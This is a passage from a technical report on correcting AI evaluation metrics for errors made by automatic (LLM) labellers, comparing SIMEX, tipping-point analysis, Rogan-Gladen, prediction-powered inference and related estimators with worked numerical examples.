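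*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) tests a new metric, EW-F1, by adding errors to labels. The metric scores how well a system recognises social signals, such as hesitation or scepticism, in video clips. Ordinary F1 treats every wrong label as equally wrong. EW-F1 gives 0.66 credit for a closely related signal and 0.33 for a more distantly related one, and gives more weight to signals that raters marked often or confidently.

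The experiment started with perfect predictions for 2,372 clips, added errors in five ways, and averaged the scores over 20 random draws for each setting. The table shows the scores after half of the eligible labels were changed. Only 1,209 of the 2,016 labels were eligible, so this changed about 30% of all labels.

| Type of damage | EW-F1 | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with a closely related signal | 0.903 | 0.743 |
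| Replace with a more distantly related signal | 0.812 | 0.716 |
| Replace with an unrelated signal | 0.673 | 0.704 |
| Delete the label | 0.826 | 0.825 |
| Add a label from outside the list of signals | 0.866 | 0.895 |

Ordinary F1 barely distinguishes the three kinds of replacement, and it scores all of them below deletion. A model would therefore get a higher F1 by predicting no label than by predicting "confusion" when the correct label was "uncertainty", whereas EW-F1 gives credit for the close prediction.

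The test confirms that EW-F1 works as designed, but the design and the test use the same list of related signals. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked whether people would judge the severity of these errors the same way.

The test also added errors to the predictions and left the answer key intact. Swapping the predictions and the key doesn't change ordinary F1, so a perfect model scored against a key with the same labels deleted would also get 0.825. Swapping them can change EW-F1, because it takes its weights from the key. The equivalence for ordinary F1 also assumes a perfect model, but real models make their own mistakes, and the best one on the video benchmark scored only 0.44.

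Scores on different scales are hard to compare. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), which compares ways of judging translation metrics, divides each drop in score by the distance between a perfect score and the score of random guesses. But a small drop on this scale doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. For the cautious and less cautious detectors compared earlier, the annotator's errors lowered the less cautious one's F1 by about 25% of this distance and its balanced accuracy by 56%, but only F1 reversed the detectors' order. The share of wrong decisions is therefore more useful than the size of the drop.

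### Adding errors to labels that are already wrong

It is tempting to run the test on the annotator's own labels, because human labels are scarce. The result then shows how the metric responds to further errors, which can be very different from how wrong it is already. This table adds the running example's errors again and again, starting from true labels:

| Metric | True labels | Annotator's labels | One more round | Two more rounds |
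|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for model A | 2% | 4.64% | 6.80% | 8.58% |
| Rate for model B | 4% | 6.28% | 8.15% | 9.68% |
| Difference | 2 points | 1.64 points | 1.34 points | 1.10 points |
| Ratio | 2 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.13 |

The first round of errors reduced the ratio from 2 to 1.35, and the second reduced it from 1.35 to 1.20. An evaluator who started with the annotator's labels would see only the second drop and might conclude that the ratio was fairly robust. A metric can look stable because earlier errors have left it little room to fall. If the flags were completely random, another round of random errors would not change the ratio.

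The differences in the table follow a simple rule. Suppose the first round of errors has a Youden's J of J₁ and a spurious detection rate of f₁, and the second has J₂ and f₂. If p is the probability that a transcript shows the behaviour, then

P(flag after round 1) = f₁ + J₁ × p

P(flag after round 2) = f₂ + J₂ × (f₁ + J₁ × p) = (f₂ + J₂ × f₁) + J₁ × J₂ × p

The combined J is J₁ × J₂. Two rounds that each have a J of 0.82 give a combined J of 0.67, so the true difference of 2 points becomes 1.34. The combined spurious detection rate is 0.03 + 0.82 × 0.03, or 5.5%. These calculations hold if the errors in each round are class-conditional and the second round depends only on the label left by the first. A second language model that reread the transcripts would not meet this condition, because it could correct some of the first model's mistakes or repeat them.

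### Projecting back to zero error

If adding errors changes a metric along a predictable curve, the evaluator can extend the curve backwards to estimate the metric without label errors. Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, uses this idea. *Correcting for bias due to categorisation based on cluster analysis* (2023) describes the usual steps. The analyst adds several levels of extra error to the data, recalculates the result many times at each level and fits a curve to the averages. Level 0 is the data as it stands, and level 1 adds as much error as the data already contains. The analyst then extends the curve to level −1, which represents no error.

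MC-SIMEX, a version of SIMEX for misclassified categories, dates from 2006. It creates data sets with extra misclassification and refits the model to each one, as *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) explains. That paper proposes an alternative that avoids the simulation.

For yes-or-no labels, the multiplication rule gives the error levels. Half a round of the running example's errors misses 7.9% of true cases and wrongly flags 1.6% of the others, giving a J of √0.82, or about 0.91. Applying half a round twice is equivalent to applying one full round.

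The accuracy of the projection depends on the curve used. The table below uses the expected values from the previous table. The straight line goes through the values for the first two sets of noisy labels, and the other curves go through the values for all three. The exponential curve has the form a + b × cᵏ, where k is the number of rounds.

| Metric | True value | Uncorrected | Straight line | Quadratic | Exponential |
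|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for model A | 2% | 4.64% | 2.48% | 2.09% | 2.00% |
| Difference | 2 points | 1.64 points | 1.94 points | 1.99 points | 2.00 points |
| Ratio | 2 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.70 |

The exponential curve is exactly right for the rate and the difference, because each round multiplies the distance of each one from its final value by 0.82. None of the curves works for the ratio, which changes most steeply near zero error, where there are no data. Projecting the two rates separately and then dividing them gives the correct value, 2.

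SIMEX also needs the right error rates. If the evaluator believed that specificity was 0.98 when it was really 0.97, even the exponential curve would put model A's rate at 3.2%. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) notes that SIMEX can work without manually annotated data, but the error rates must then come from somewhere else. It adds that SIMEX may be unnecessarily complicated when human labels are available. SIMEX is most useful for metrics that have no correction formula, such as average episode length.

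SIMEX can adjust a metric in the wrong direction if the simulated errors differ in kind from the real ones. For example, a detector that copied the annotator's labels exactly would have an apparent balanced accuracy of 1 but a true balanced accuracy of 0.91. Adding independent errors to the labels would lower the apparent score, so SIMEX would extrapolate to a value above 1.

### How much error would change the decision?

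A perturbation test shows the typical effect of an assumed kind of error. Tipping-point analysis finds the smallest amount of a specified error that would change a decision.

In the two-model example, the annotator flags 464 transcripts from model A and 628 from model B. Spurious detections would account for the whole gap if the annotator made 164 more of them on model B than on model A. That would take a spurious detection rate about 1.7 percentage points higher on model B, such as 4.7% instead of 3%.

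An audit of 500 random transcripts from each model couldn't rule this out, because the difference between the two spurious detection rates would be uncertain by about 2.1 points either way. Auditing 100 flagged and 400 unflagged transcripts from each would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.8 points, which would probably be enough. The gap could also disappear if the annotator had missed 164 more cases from model A than from model B, so the evaluator should check for missed cases too.

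Calculating a separate range for each model can make a comparison look less certain than it is. Suppose the labeller's sensitivity is 0.85 for both models, and its specificity is also the same for both but could be anywhere between 0.95 and 0.98. Model A's true rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 3.2%, and model B's from 2.0% to 5.2%. The ranges overlap, but model B's rate is about 2 points higher at every possible specificity. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* about rules for rejecting an image classifier's uncertain predictions. Bounding the difference between two rules directly can show which is better, even if their separate ranges overlap.

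#### Tipping points in a study of refusals

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) tested whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request. The study relies on models sometimes refusing a prompt and sometimes answering a nearly identical one. It covers 15 models in two public collections of conversations, and a language model labelled which responses were refusals. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and collection with precise enough data, a refusal significantly reduced the chance that the user sent another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points.

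These results could be wrong if the labelling errors were related to what users did next. For example, the annotator might count "I can't do X, but here is Y" as a refusal. In the worst case, none of the users who received such mislabelled answers continued the conversation, so the errors made refusals look more harmful than they were. Let m be the share of users who continued after a labelled refusal and u the estimated share who would have continued without one. If a fraction e of the labelled refusals were really answers, the true share after a refusal would be m / (1 − e). The effect disappears when this equals u, which gives

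tipping point = 1 − m / u

Kireyev's figures for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 imply that m was about 16.5% and u about 33.9%. The effect would therefore disappear only if 51% of the responses labelled as refusals were really answers. A second classifier, WildGuard, gave a different label to 11.7% of them.

The opposite error is also possible. If some responses labelled as answers were really refusals, and every user who received one continued, the tipping point would be (u − m) / (1 − m). The table compares both tipping points with WildGuard's disagreement for four of the seven significant results. "Risky" means that Kireyev oversampled prompts that a moderation tool had flagged.

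| Model and data | Effect (points) | False refusals: tipping point | False refusals: disagreement | Missed refusals: tipping point | Missed refusals: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky | −17.4 | 51.3% | 11.7% | 20.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, general | −7.6 | 42.0% | 20.3% | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o, risky | −2.9 | 28.9% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | 24.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.6% |

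For all seven results, the tipping points for false refusals were between 24% and 51%, at least twice the observed disagreement. The margins for missed refusals were much narrower for GPT-4o and Vicuna-13b, though that calculation assumes every user with a missed refusal kept going. When Kireyev repeated the whole analysis with WildGuard's labels, both GPT-4o results remained significant, but Vicuna-13b's effect shrank to −1.8 points and was no longer significant.

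Kireyev also checked the formula by changing the labels and rerunning the full analysis for two results. The sign changed earlier than predicted, at 24.5% instead of 28.9% for GPT-4o on risky prompts, and at 17.6% instead of 31.5% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The formula holds u fixed, but relabelling a false refusal as an answer also changes the comparison group. Near the tipping point, an evaluator should therefore rerun the full analysis and not rely on the formula alone.

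WildGuard may share some of the first classifier's mistakes, so human labels for a sample of refusals and answers would give a better estimate of the error rates.

#### Worst-case bounds on label flips

Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a simpler worst-case method. A language model labelled the design of 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks, and Wang compared papers from January to August 2024 with those from the same months of 2026. To test the trends, Wang assumed that up to 5% of each year's labels were wrong and that all the errors counted against the trend. If k of n papers are labelled as having some feature, the true share is then within about 5 percentage points of k/n, so a measured change between two years could be off by up to 10 points in either direction.

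| Feature | Observed change (points) | Range with up to 5% wrong labels each year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests AI agents | +19.3 | +9.3 to +29.3 |
| Involves interaction | +18.7 | +8.7 to +28.6 |
| Language model does the scoring | +14.5 | +4.5 to +24.5 |
| Scores by running code or checking the environment | +11.6 | +1.6 to +21.5 |
| Language model generates test material | +1.8 | −8.2 to +11.8 |
| English only | +3.0 | −6.9 to +13.0 |
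| Fixed set of tasks | −0.8 | −10.0 to +9.2 |

With 5% of labels wrong in each year, the four large increases would remain, but the three smaller changes could reverse. A change would disappear only if the error rate in each year reached half the size of the change and all the errors exaggerated it. For the rise in scoring by language models, that rate is about 7%. Wang stresses that the 5% is an assumption. A check of 100 papers found that 99 belonged in the collection, but it did not measure the accuracy of these labels.

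Random errors would make the observed change smaller than the real one. If 5% of labels in each year were wrong at random, J would be 0.9, and the observed rise of 14.5 points would correspond to a true rise of about 16.1 points, compared with 4.5 in the worst case.

A 5% bound on label errors is far too loose for rare behaviour. In the running example, it would allow 500 wrong labels, more than the 464 flags, so model A's true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 9.6%. An audit can provide separate limits on missed and spurious detections, which are more informative.

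### Choosing a metric for a release decision

Suppose a developer will hold back a new model if it shows some behaviour more than 1.5 times as often as its predecessor. The predecessor's true rate is 2%, and there are 10,000 transcripts from each model. The evaluator considers four rules for holding back the new model:

- **More flags:** it has more flagged transcripts than its predecessor.
- **Raw ratio:** its flagged share is more than 1.5 times its predecessor's.
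- **Difference:** its flagged share is more than 0.82 points higher. At a base rate of 2%, 1.5 times the predecessor's rate is 1 point higher, and the annotator's J shrinks that to 0.82.
- **Checked ratio:** people read all the flagged transcripts, and the new model has more than 1.5 times as many confirmed cases.

The evaluator needs to test the rules on a model with a true rate of 4%, which should be held back, and on one with a true rate of 2.4%, which should be released. The table shows roughly how often each rule would lead to the wrong decision once sampling noise is included. The last two columns add differential error. In one, the annotator's specificity falls to 0.96 on the new model, and in the other its sensitivity falls to 0.60.

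| Rule | True rate 4%, equal errors | True rate 2.4%, equal errors | True rate 2.4%, more spurious flags | True rate 4%, more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flags | under 1% | 86% | nearly 100% | 2% |
| Raw ratio | 96% | under 1% | under 1% | nearly 100% |
| Difference | 1% | 5% | 94% | 72% |
| Checked ratio | under 1% | 2% | 2% | 73% |

Checking which model has more flags is the most robust way to rank the two models, but it doesn't answer the developer's question, because it would hold back a model that was only slightly worse. The raw ratio matches the wording of the question, but a developer using it would release almost every model, because spurious flags pull it towards 1. Testing the ratio only on the model that should be released would have made it look excellent.

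The difference works well if the annotator has the same error rates on both models, but its limit of 0.82 points depends on the predecessor's rate. If the true rates were 1% for the predecessor and 1.8% for the new model, their ratio of 1.8 would exceed the limit of 1.5, but the new model would still pass because the difference is only 0.8 points. Lowering the limit on the raw ratio to 1.18 would have much the same effect as using the difference, and it would have the same weakness when spurious flags are more common on the new model.

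The checked ratio is the best choice here. It measures what the developer cares about, doesn't depend on the predecessor's rate and is unaffected by spurious flags if the reviewers are accurate. Reviewers have to read about 960 to 1,090 transcripts. If that is too many, the difference is a reasonable substitute, provided an audit of each model shows nearly equal specificity.

The checked ratio can still fail if the annotator misses more cases on the new model. With a true rate of 4%, the expected ratio falls to 1.5 when the annotator's sensitivity on the new model drops from 0.85 to about 0.64. An evaluator who chooses this metric should therefore use any remaining review time to look for missed cases in the new model's unflagged transcripts.

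## Correcting a rate with human labels

The annotator in the running example flags 4.64% of transcripts when the true rate is 2%. An evaluator who wants to publish the rate itself can use human labels to remove this bias. But if the calibration sample is random, the evaluator could also ignore the annotator and report the share of the sample that reviewers labelled as true cases. A correction is useful only if its estimate is more precise than the one from human labels alone.

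### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The expected reported rate is J × π + (1 − specificity), where π is the true rate. Solving for π gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / J

For the running example, the corrected rate is (0.0464 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.82 = 0.0164 / 0.82, or 2%. The numerator subtracts the 3% of transcripts that the annotator would flag even if none showed the behaviour. Dividing by J then reverses the shrinkage in the remainder. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language models that judge answers.

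The result depends heavily on specificity because the numerator is the small difference between 4.64% and 3%. A specificity of 0.96 gives a corrected rate of 0.8%, and 0.98 gives 3.2%. Sensitivity matters much less, since changing it from 0.85 to 0.75 or 0.95 would give 2.3% or 1.8%. If the estimated specificity falls below 0.9536, the corrected rate is negative and the evaluator has to report zero, which would happen in roughly one in forty audits of 500 random transcripts.

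The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the reported rate and n is the number of transcripts with only the annotator's label. The calibration sample contains m₀ transcripts without the behaviour and m₁ with it. A random calibration sample of 500 would give m₀ ≈ 490 and m₁ ≈ 10, leaving n = 9,500. The 95% interval then extends 1.95 percentage points on either side of the estimate. About 85% of the variance comes from uncertainty in specificity, so running the annotator on more transcripts would barely narrow the interval.

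For small samples, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a confidence interval that Lang and Reiczigel derived in 2014. The method adds one correct and one wrong label to the counts used to estimate sensitivity, does the same for specificity, and adds about two flagged and two unflagged transcripts to the counts used for the reported rate. These additions stop the interval from becoming far too narrow when a small sample contains no errors. The method then recalculates the estimate and its variance, shifts the centre of the interval slightly, and cuts off any part below 0 or above 1.

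Suppose the audit finds that the annotator caught 9 of 10 true cases and wrongly flagged 15 of the 490 others. The adjusted sensitivity is 10/12, the adjusted specificity is 476/492, and the interval runs from 0% to 3.9%. The interval includes zero even though the reviewers found ten true cases, because the correction uses the audit only to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and doesn't use the number of true cases in a random sample.

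The paper tested the interval in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test cases and 200 human labels. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate tried, while an uncorrected interval almost never did at most rates. The paper also tested the interval on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous responses. For six models' win rates, the intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That width may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but it would be useless for a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time.

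### Dividing the labels between the two groups

If the evaluator can choose how many human-labelled cases of each kind to include, the paper recommends approximately

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

The evaluator first labels a small pilot, for example ten cases of each kind, to get rough error rates. In the running example, the ratio is 20.6 × 0.447, or 9.2, so 500 labels would divide into 451 transcripts without the behaviour and 49 with it.

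| Division of 500 labels (without / with the behaviour) | Approximate 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| 250 / 250 | 2.58 points |
| 451 / 49 (the recommended rule) | 1.96 points |
| 490 / 10 (a random sample) | 1.95 points |
| 480 / 20 (the best division) | 1.93 points |

The rule is much better than an equal division but no better than a random sample. It uses the reported rate in place of the true rate, which is less than half as large here, so it requires too many true cases. Those cases also take more human labelling to find when the behaviour is rare.

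### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures the annotator's overall bias on a random sample and subtracts it:

1. Have people label a random sample of the transcripts.
2. Calculate the share of the other transcripts that the annotator flags.
3. In the sample, subtract the human rate from the flagged share. This is the estimated bias.
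4. Subtract the bias from the flagged share in step 2.

In the audit above, the annotator flagged 24 of the 500 sampled transcripts (4.8%), and the reviewers found 10 true cases (2.0%), so the estimated bias is 2.8 percentage points. The annotator flagged 440 of the other 9,500 transcripts, or 4.63%. The corrected rate is therefore 4.63% − 2.8%, or about 1.8%.

The same calculation can start from the human rate and adjust it according to whether the sample happened to contain unusually many or few flags:

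estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged share elsewhere − flagged share in sample)

PPI sets λ to 1, and setting it to 0 gives the human labels alone. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), chooses the λ that minimises the variance. If m is the number of human labels, this is

λ = n/(n + m) × covariance of the two labels / variance of the annotator's label

In the running example, λ is 0.95 × 0.0161 / 0.0442, or about 0.35. The fraction 0.0161 / 0.0442 is the precision of the flags minus the share of true cases among unflagged transcripts (0.366 − 0.003). Each extra flag in the sample therefore comes with about 0.36 extra true cases on average, but PPI adjusts the estimate as if it came with one.

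If sensitivity and specificity come from the same sample, the Rogan-Gladen correction fits the same formula with λ = 1/J, which is 1.22 here, so it adjusts the rate even more than PPI does.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, propose an "efficient" estimator, meaning that in large samples no other standard method has a lower variance under the same assumptions. For yes-or-no labels, it comes down to a simple calculation:

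estimate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × share of true cases among the unflagged

The precision (9/24) and the share of true cases among unflagged transcripts (1/476) come from the human labels. The shares of flagged and unflagged transcripts (0.0464 and 0.9536) come from the annotator's labels on the whole collection. The estimated rate is 0.0464 × 9/24 + 0.9536 × 1/476, or 1.94%. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to PPI++ when the labels are yes-or-no and the samples are large.

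When the automatic annotator gives a rating, the evaluator can calculate the average human label at each rating instead of relying on the single λ in PPI++. The two methods can then give different results. In simulations with three ratings, Chen and colleagues found that using the averages gave narrower confidence intervals than PPI++ if the human scores did not rise in a straight line with the ratings.

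### What 500 human labels buy

All four methods would give 2% on average, or very close to it, but they react differently to an unlucky sample. This table applies them to three possible samples of 500 transcripts from the running example:

| Calibration sample | Human labels alone | PPI++ | PPI | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 true cases (9 caught), 15 spurious detections | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
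| 10 true cases (9 caught), 20 spurious detections | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 14 true cases (12 caught), 15 spurious detections | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Five extra spurious detections in the sample don't affect the human rate, but they cut the PPI and Rogan-Gladen estimates by more than half. About one sample in ten would contain 20 or more spurious detections. Four extra true cases make the human rate too high, and the annotator's labels then help because they show that the sample has more flags than usual. PPI++ is a compromise between the risk of extra spurious detections and the risk of extra true cases.

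The next table gives approximate 95% half-widths, calculated with the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues. It includes the strict threshold from earlier sections (sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.995) and a more common behaviour.

| Method | Original annotator, true rate 2% | Strict threshold, true rate 2% | Original annotator, true rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.95 | 1.26 | 2.55 |
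| PPI | 1.62 | 0.96 | 2.19 |
| Human labels alone | 1.23 | 1.23 | 3.51 |
| PPI++ or the efficient estimator | 1.04 | 0.88 | 2.06 |

With the original annotator and a 2% rate, Rogan-Gladen and PPI both give worse estimates than the human labels alone. PPI++ improves on the human labels alone by only 15%, the same gain as having about 700 human labels instead of 500.

The automatic labels help so little because most of the flags are spurious. They measure the annotator's flag rate, 4.64% of transcripts, very precisely, but the evaluator still has to learn from a few human labels how many of those flags are correct. The correlation between the annotator's labels and the true ones is 0.55, so PPI++ could remove at most 30% of the variance (the square of the correlation), even with an unlimited number of automatic labels. At a true rate of 20%, the correlation is 0.83, and 500 human labels combined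 with the automatic ones give an estimate as precise as about 1,440 human labels alone. The strict threshold also makes the labels more useful for a rare behaviour, despite its lower J.

PPI beats human labels alone only if the annotator makes roughly fewer errors than there are true cases. In the running example, it makes 324 errors, more than the 200 true cases. For Rogan-Gladen, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a condition for annotators with equal sensitivity and specificity. Both must be at least 98.1% when the true rate is 2%, and at least 85% even when it is 50%.

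The published comparisons mostly involve common outcomes. Chen and colleagues simulated true rates from 10% to 90% and found that PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both only 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The usual formula, applied to the same 41 to 49 human votes alone, gives narrower intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their labels probably added little.

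The choice of transcripts to label can matter more than the choice of formula. If reviewers label 100 flagged and 400 unflagged transcripts, as in the stratified audit described earlier, the efficient estimator's half-width falls from 1.04 to about 0.70 points. If they find 37 true cases among the flagged transcripts and 1 among the unflagged, the estimate is 0.0464 × 0.37 + 0.9536 × 0.0025, or 1.96%.

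### Why the intervals may be too narrow

These half-widths assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution, which is doubtful when the sample contains about ten true cases. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) simulated a one-in-a-million event over enough trials to expect ten occurrences. The normal 95% interval contained the true probability 92.6% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the Wilson interval and 97.5% for an exact one. With five expected occurrences, the normal interval's coverage fell to 87.0%.

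The normal interval also tends to err in the unsafe direction, by being too low. At a true rate of 2%, a sample of 500 contains five or fewer true cases about 6% or 7% of the time, and the whole interval then lies below 2%. It lies entirely above 2% less than 1% of the time. With ten true cases, the normal interval for the human labels alone is 0.8% to 3.2%, and the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 3.6%.

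PPI++ usually estimates λ from the same human labels that it uses to estimate the rate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this slightly biases the estimate. The usual interval is also always narrower than the interval from human labels alone, even when PPI++ is less accurate. In the paper's experiment with protein data and 20 human labels, 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

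Cross-fitting is the standard remedy. The evaluator splits the human labels into two halves, estimates λ from one half and the rate from the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias but doesn't make λ easier to estimate. In the running example, the exact variance formula in Mani and colleagues gives a half-width of about 1.1 points with 500 labels. With fewer than about 150 labels, cross-fitted PPI++ would be less precise than the human labels alone. For normally distributed data with the same correlation, the threshold under their rule is about 11 labels, so a rule of thumb based on such data could badly mislead someone studying a rare behaviour.

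Using the calibration labels to improve the annotator can make the corrected rate's confidence intervals unreliable. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested PPI with a prediction rule fitted to the same human labels then used to correct it. When 10% of the data had human labels, 95% intervals contained the true value about 58% of the time. Coverage rose to 84% with 20% labelled, and cross-fitting brought it close to 95%. This is another reason to leave the annotator unchanged once the audit has begun.

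Intervals can also be too narrow if the human labels come from only a few clusters, such as repeated attempts at a few tasks. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts PPI++ to clustered data and tests it on labels from news broadcasts. When people had labelled only about 15 broadcasts from one of the periods being compared, its 95% intervals contained the true difference 81% of the time, and intervals based on human labels alone did no better. An evaluator should therefore spread the labels over many tasks.

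### When the calibration sample comes from elsewhere

Two papers appear to give opposite advice. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the annotator is perfect, in which case the variances are equal. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends Rogan-Gladen because it stays unbiased when the calibration sample has a different base rate from the transcripts under evaluation.

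Both results are correct, but they apply to different kinds of calibration sample. The proof assumes that the sample is a random part of the collection, and Chen and colleagues leave other cases to future work. The other paper considers non-random samples, such as an old set of labelled transcripts in which the behaviour was more common.

The table shows the rate each method would estimate for the running example, with unlimited data, if the calibration sample differed from the collection in one of two ways. The true rate is 2% in every case.

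| Method | Calibration base rate is 20%, error rates are the same | Calibration specificity is 0.98, base rate is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| PPI | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| PPI++ or the efficient estimator | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Rogan-Gladen requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration sample as in the collection. PPI requires the average difference between the annotator's labels and the human labels to match between the two. The efficient estimator requires the same precision and the same share of true cases among unflagged transcripts, both of which change with the base rate. A random sample meets all these conditions, apart from chance differences, so PPI++ is the better choice when the calibration sample is random.

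*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms that Rogan-Gladen is more accurate when the base rate changes, although the paper favours its own calibration method. When the share of positive cases in the calibration data was 30% or 70%, the paper's method was off by 14 percentage points, while the average bias of Rogan-Gladen stayed below 0.7 points. When the base rate did not change, the paper's method needed far fewer human labels for the same precision.

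PPI++ assumes that the human-labelled sample is representative of the collection, so the evaluator should first check how the sample was drawn. If a computer picked the transcripts at random from that collection and people labelled all of them, there is little else to check. Otherwise, comparing the share of transcripts the automatic labeller flagged in the sample with the share it flagged in the rest of the collection can reveal a mismatch. For a random sample of 500, the two shares should be within about 1.9 points of each other, so 4.8% against 4.6% doesn't suggest a mismatch. A calibration set with a base rate of 20% would have a flagged share of 19.4%, well outside that range. Similar shares don't prove that the sample is representative, because it could have more true cases but fewer false positives, leaving the flagged share about the same.

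Checking the assumption behind Rogan-Gladen requires some new labels. The correction implies that the precision of the current flags is sensitivity times the corrected rate, divided by the reported rate, which is 37% in the running example. If the assumption holds, reviewers who label a random sample of 50 current flags should find about 18 true cases. They would find about 29 if specificity on the new transcripts were 0.98, and about 7 if it were 0.96. This tests specificity well but is a weak check on sensitivity.

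If the error rates depend on an observable feature, such as transcript length, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating them separately for short and long transcripts, correcting each group and then combining the results. This requires enough human labels in every group. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns of a similar problem with using one calibration set to correct several models, because the error rates may differ between models.

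### Limiting the plausible error rates

Maximum likelihood estimates the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together by finding the values that make all the observed labels most probable. With yes-or-no labels and a large random sample, it is as precise as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on the annotator's error rates, so that a small sample can't lead to implausible estimates of those rates.

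The limits come from the human labels. All sensitivities between 0 and 1 start as equally likely, as do all rates of spurious detection. The calibration sample updates these two distributions, and the middle 75% of each becomes the permitted range. If the annotator caught 9 of 10 true cases and wrongly flagged 15 of 490 others, sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.71 and 0.94, and specificity between about 0.958 and 0.976. The limits would change nothing for this sample, because the unconstrained estimates are already inside those ranges. They matter when the two sets of labels imply different error rates.

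Shen and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing small samples of human labels from existing datasets. They estimated how often a small language model misclassified comments in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, and how often another model gave unsafe responses in SafeRLHF. The limits reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and the efficient estimator. This is roughly like making the interval 5% narrower.

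Dividing the cases by the judge's confidence and applying the method within each group reduced the error more, by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF. The improvement was largest when human labels were scarce. This version uses information that the simple method does not, since a flag is more likely to be right when the judge's confidence is high.

Limits on the annotator's error rates that come from outside the sample could help much more, but they are risky. According to the formulas in Shen and colleagues, an evaluator who knew the exact error rates in the running example could reduce the half-width from 1.04 points to about 0.48. But assuming a specificity one point too low would lower the estimated rate by about one point, and collecting more data would not remove this bias. The assumed specificity would have to be within about half a point of the true value to improve on the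 unconstrained estimate. Assuming a sensitivity one point too low would move the estimate by only about 0.02 points.

Their theory covers fixed values for the error rates but not ranges calculated from the same human labels that the estimate uses, so the evidence for the practical version is experimental.

### Testing a rate against a limit

A developer may need to show that a model's failure rate is below some limit, with at most a 5% chance of passing a model that is exactly at the limit. For the annotator in the running example, a true rate of 3% converts to a reported rate of 5.46%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) add a safety margin to this conversion because the evaluator has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

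The margin is 1.645 times the standard error of the difference between the reported rate and the converted limit. With 500 random human labels, it is about 1.40 percentage points, so the model passes only if the annotator flags less than 4.06% of its transcripts. Model A, with a true rate of 2% and an expected reported rate of 4.64%, would pass about a quarter of the time. The annotator's labels make the test worse, because with the human labels alone the evaluator would pass a model with at most 8 true cases among 500, and model A would pass about a third of the time.

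Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their test is more likely to pass a safe model than a test that uses human labels alone. In this example, the condition requires J² to exceed 1.72, but it is 0.67. The human labels alone are also too few for a dependable decision. Reviewers would need to label about 1,590 random transcripts to give model A an 80% chance of passing.

Automatic labels were more useful in the experiments, where failures were more common. One simulation used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 automatic ones. Feng and colleagues also tested small language models on Jigsaw, a hate-speech dataset and SafeRLHF. The test kept the risk of wrongly passing a model near the intended 5%. When the judge was accurate, it also passed more safe models than a test using human labels alone. Tests based on PPI usually passed even more. All the practical methods did much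 worse than a test that used the judge's exact error rates, so much of the difficulty came from estimating those rates.

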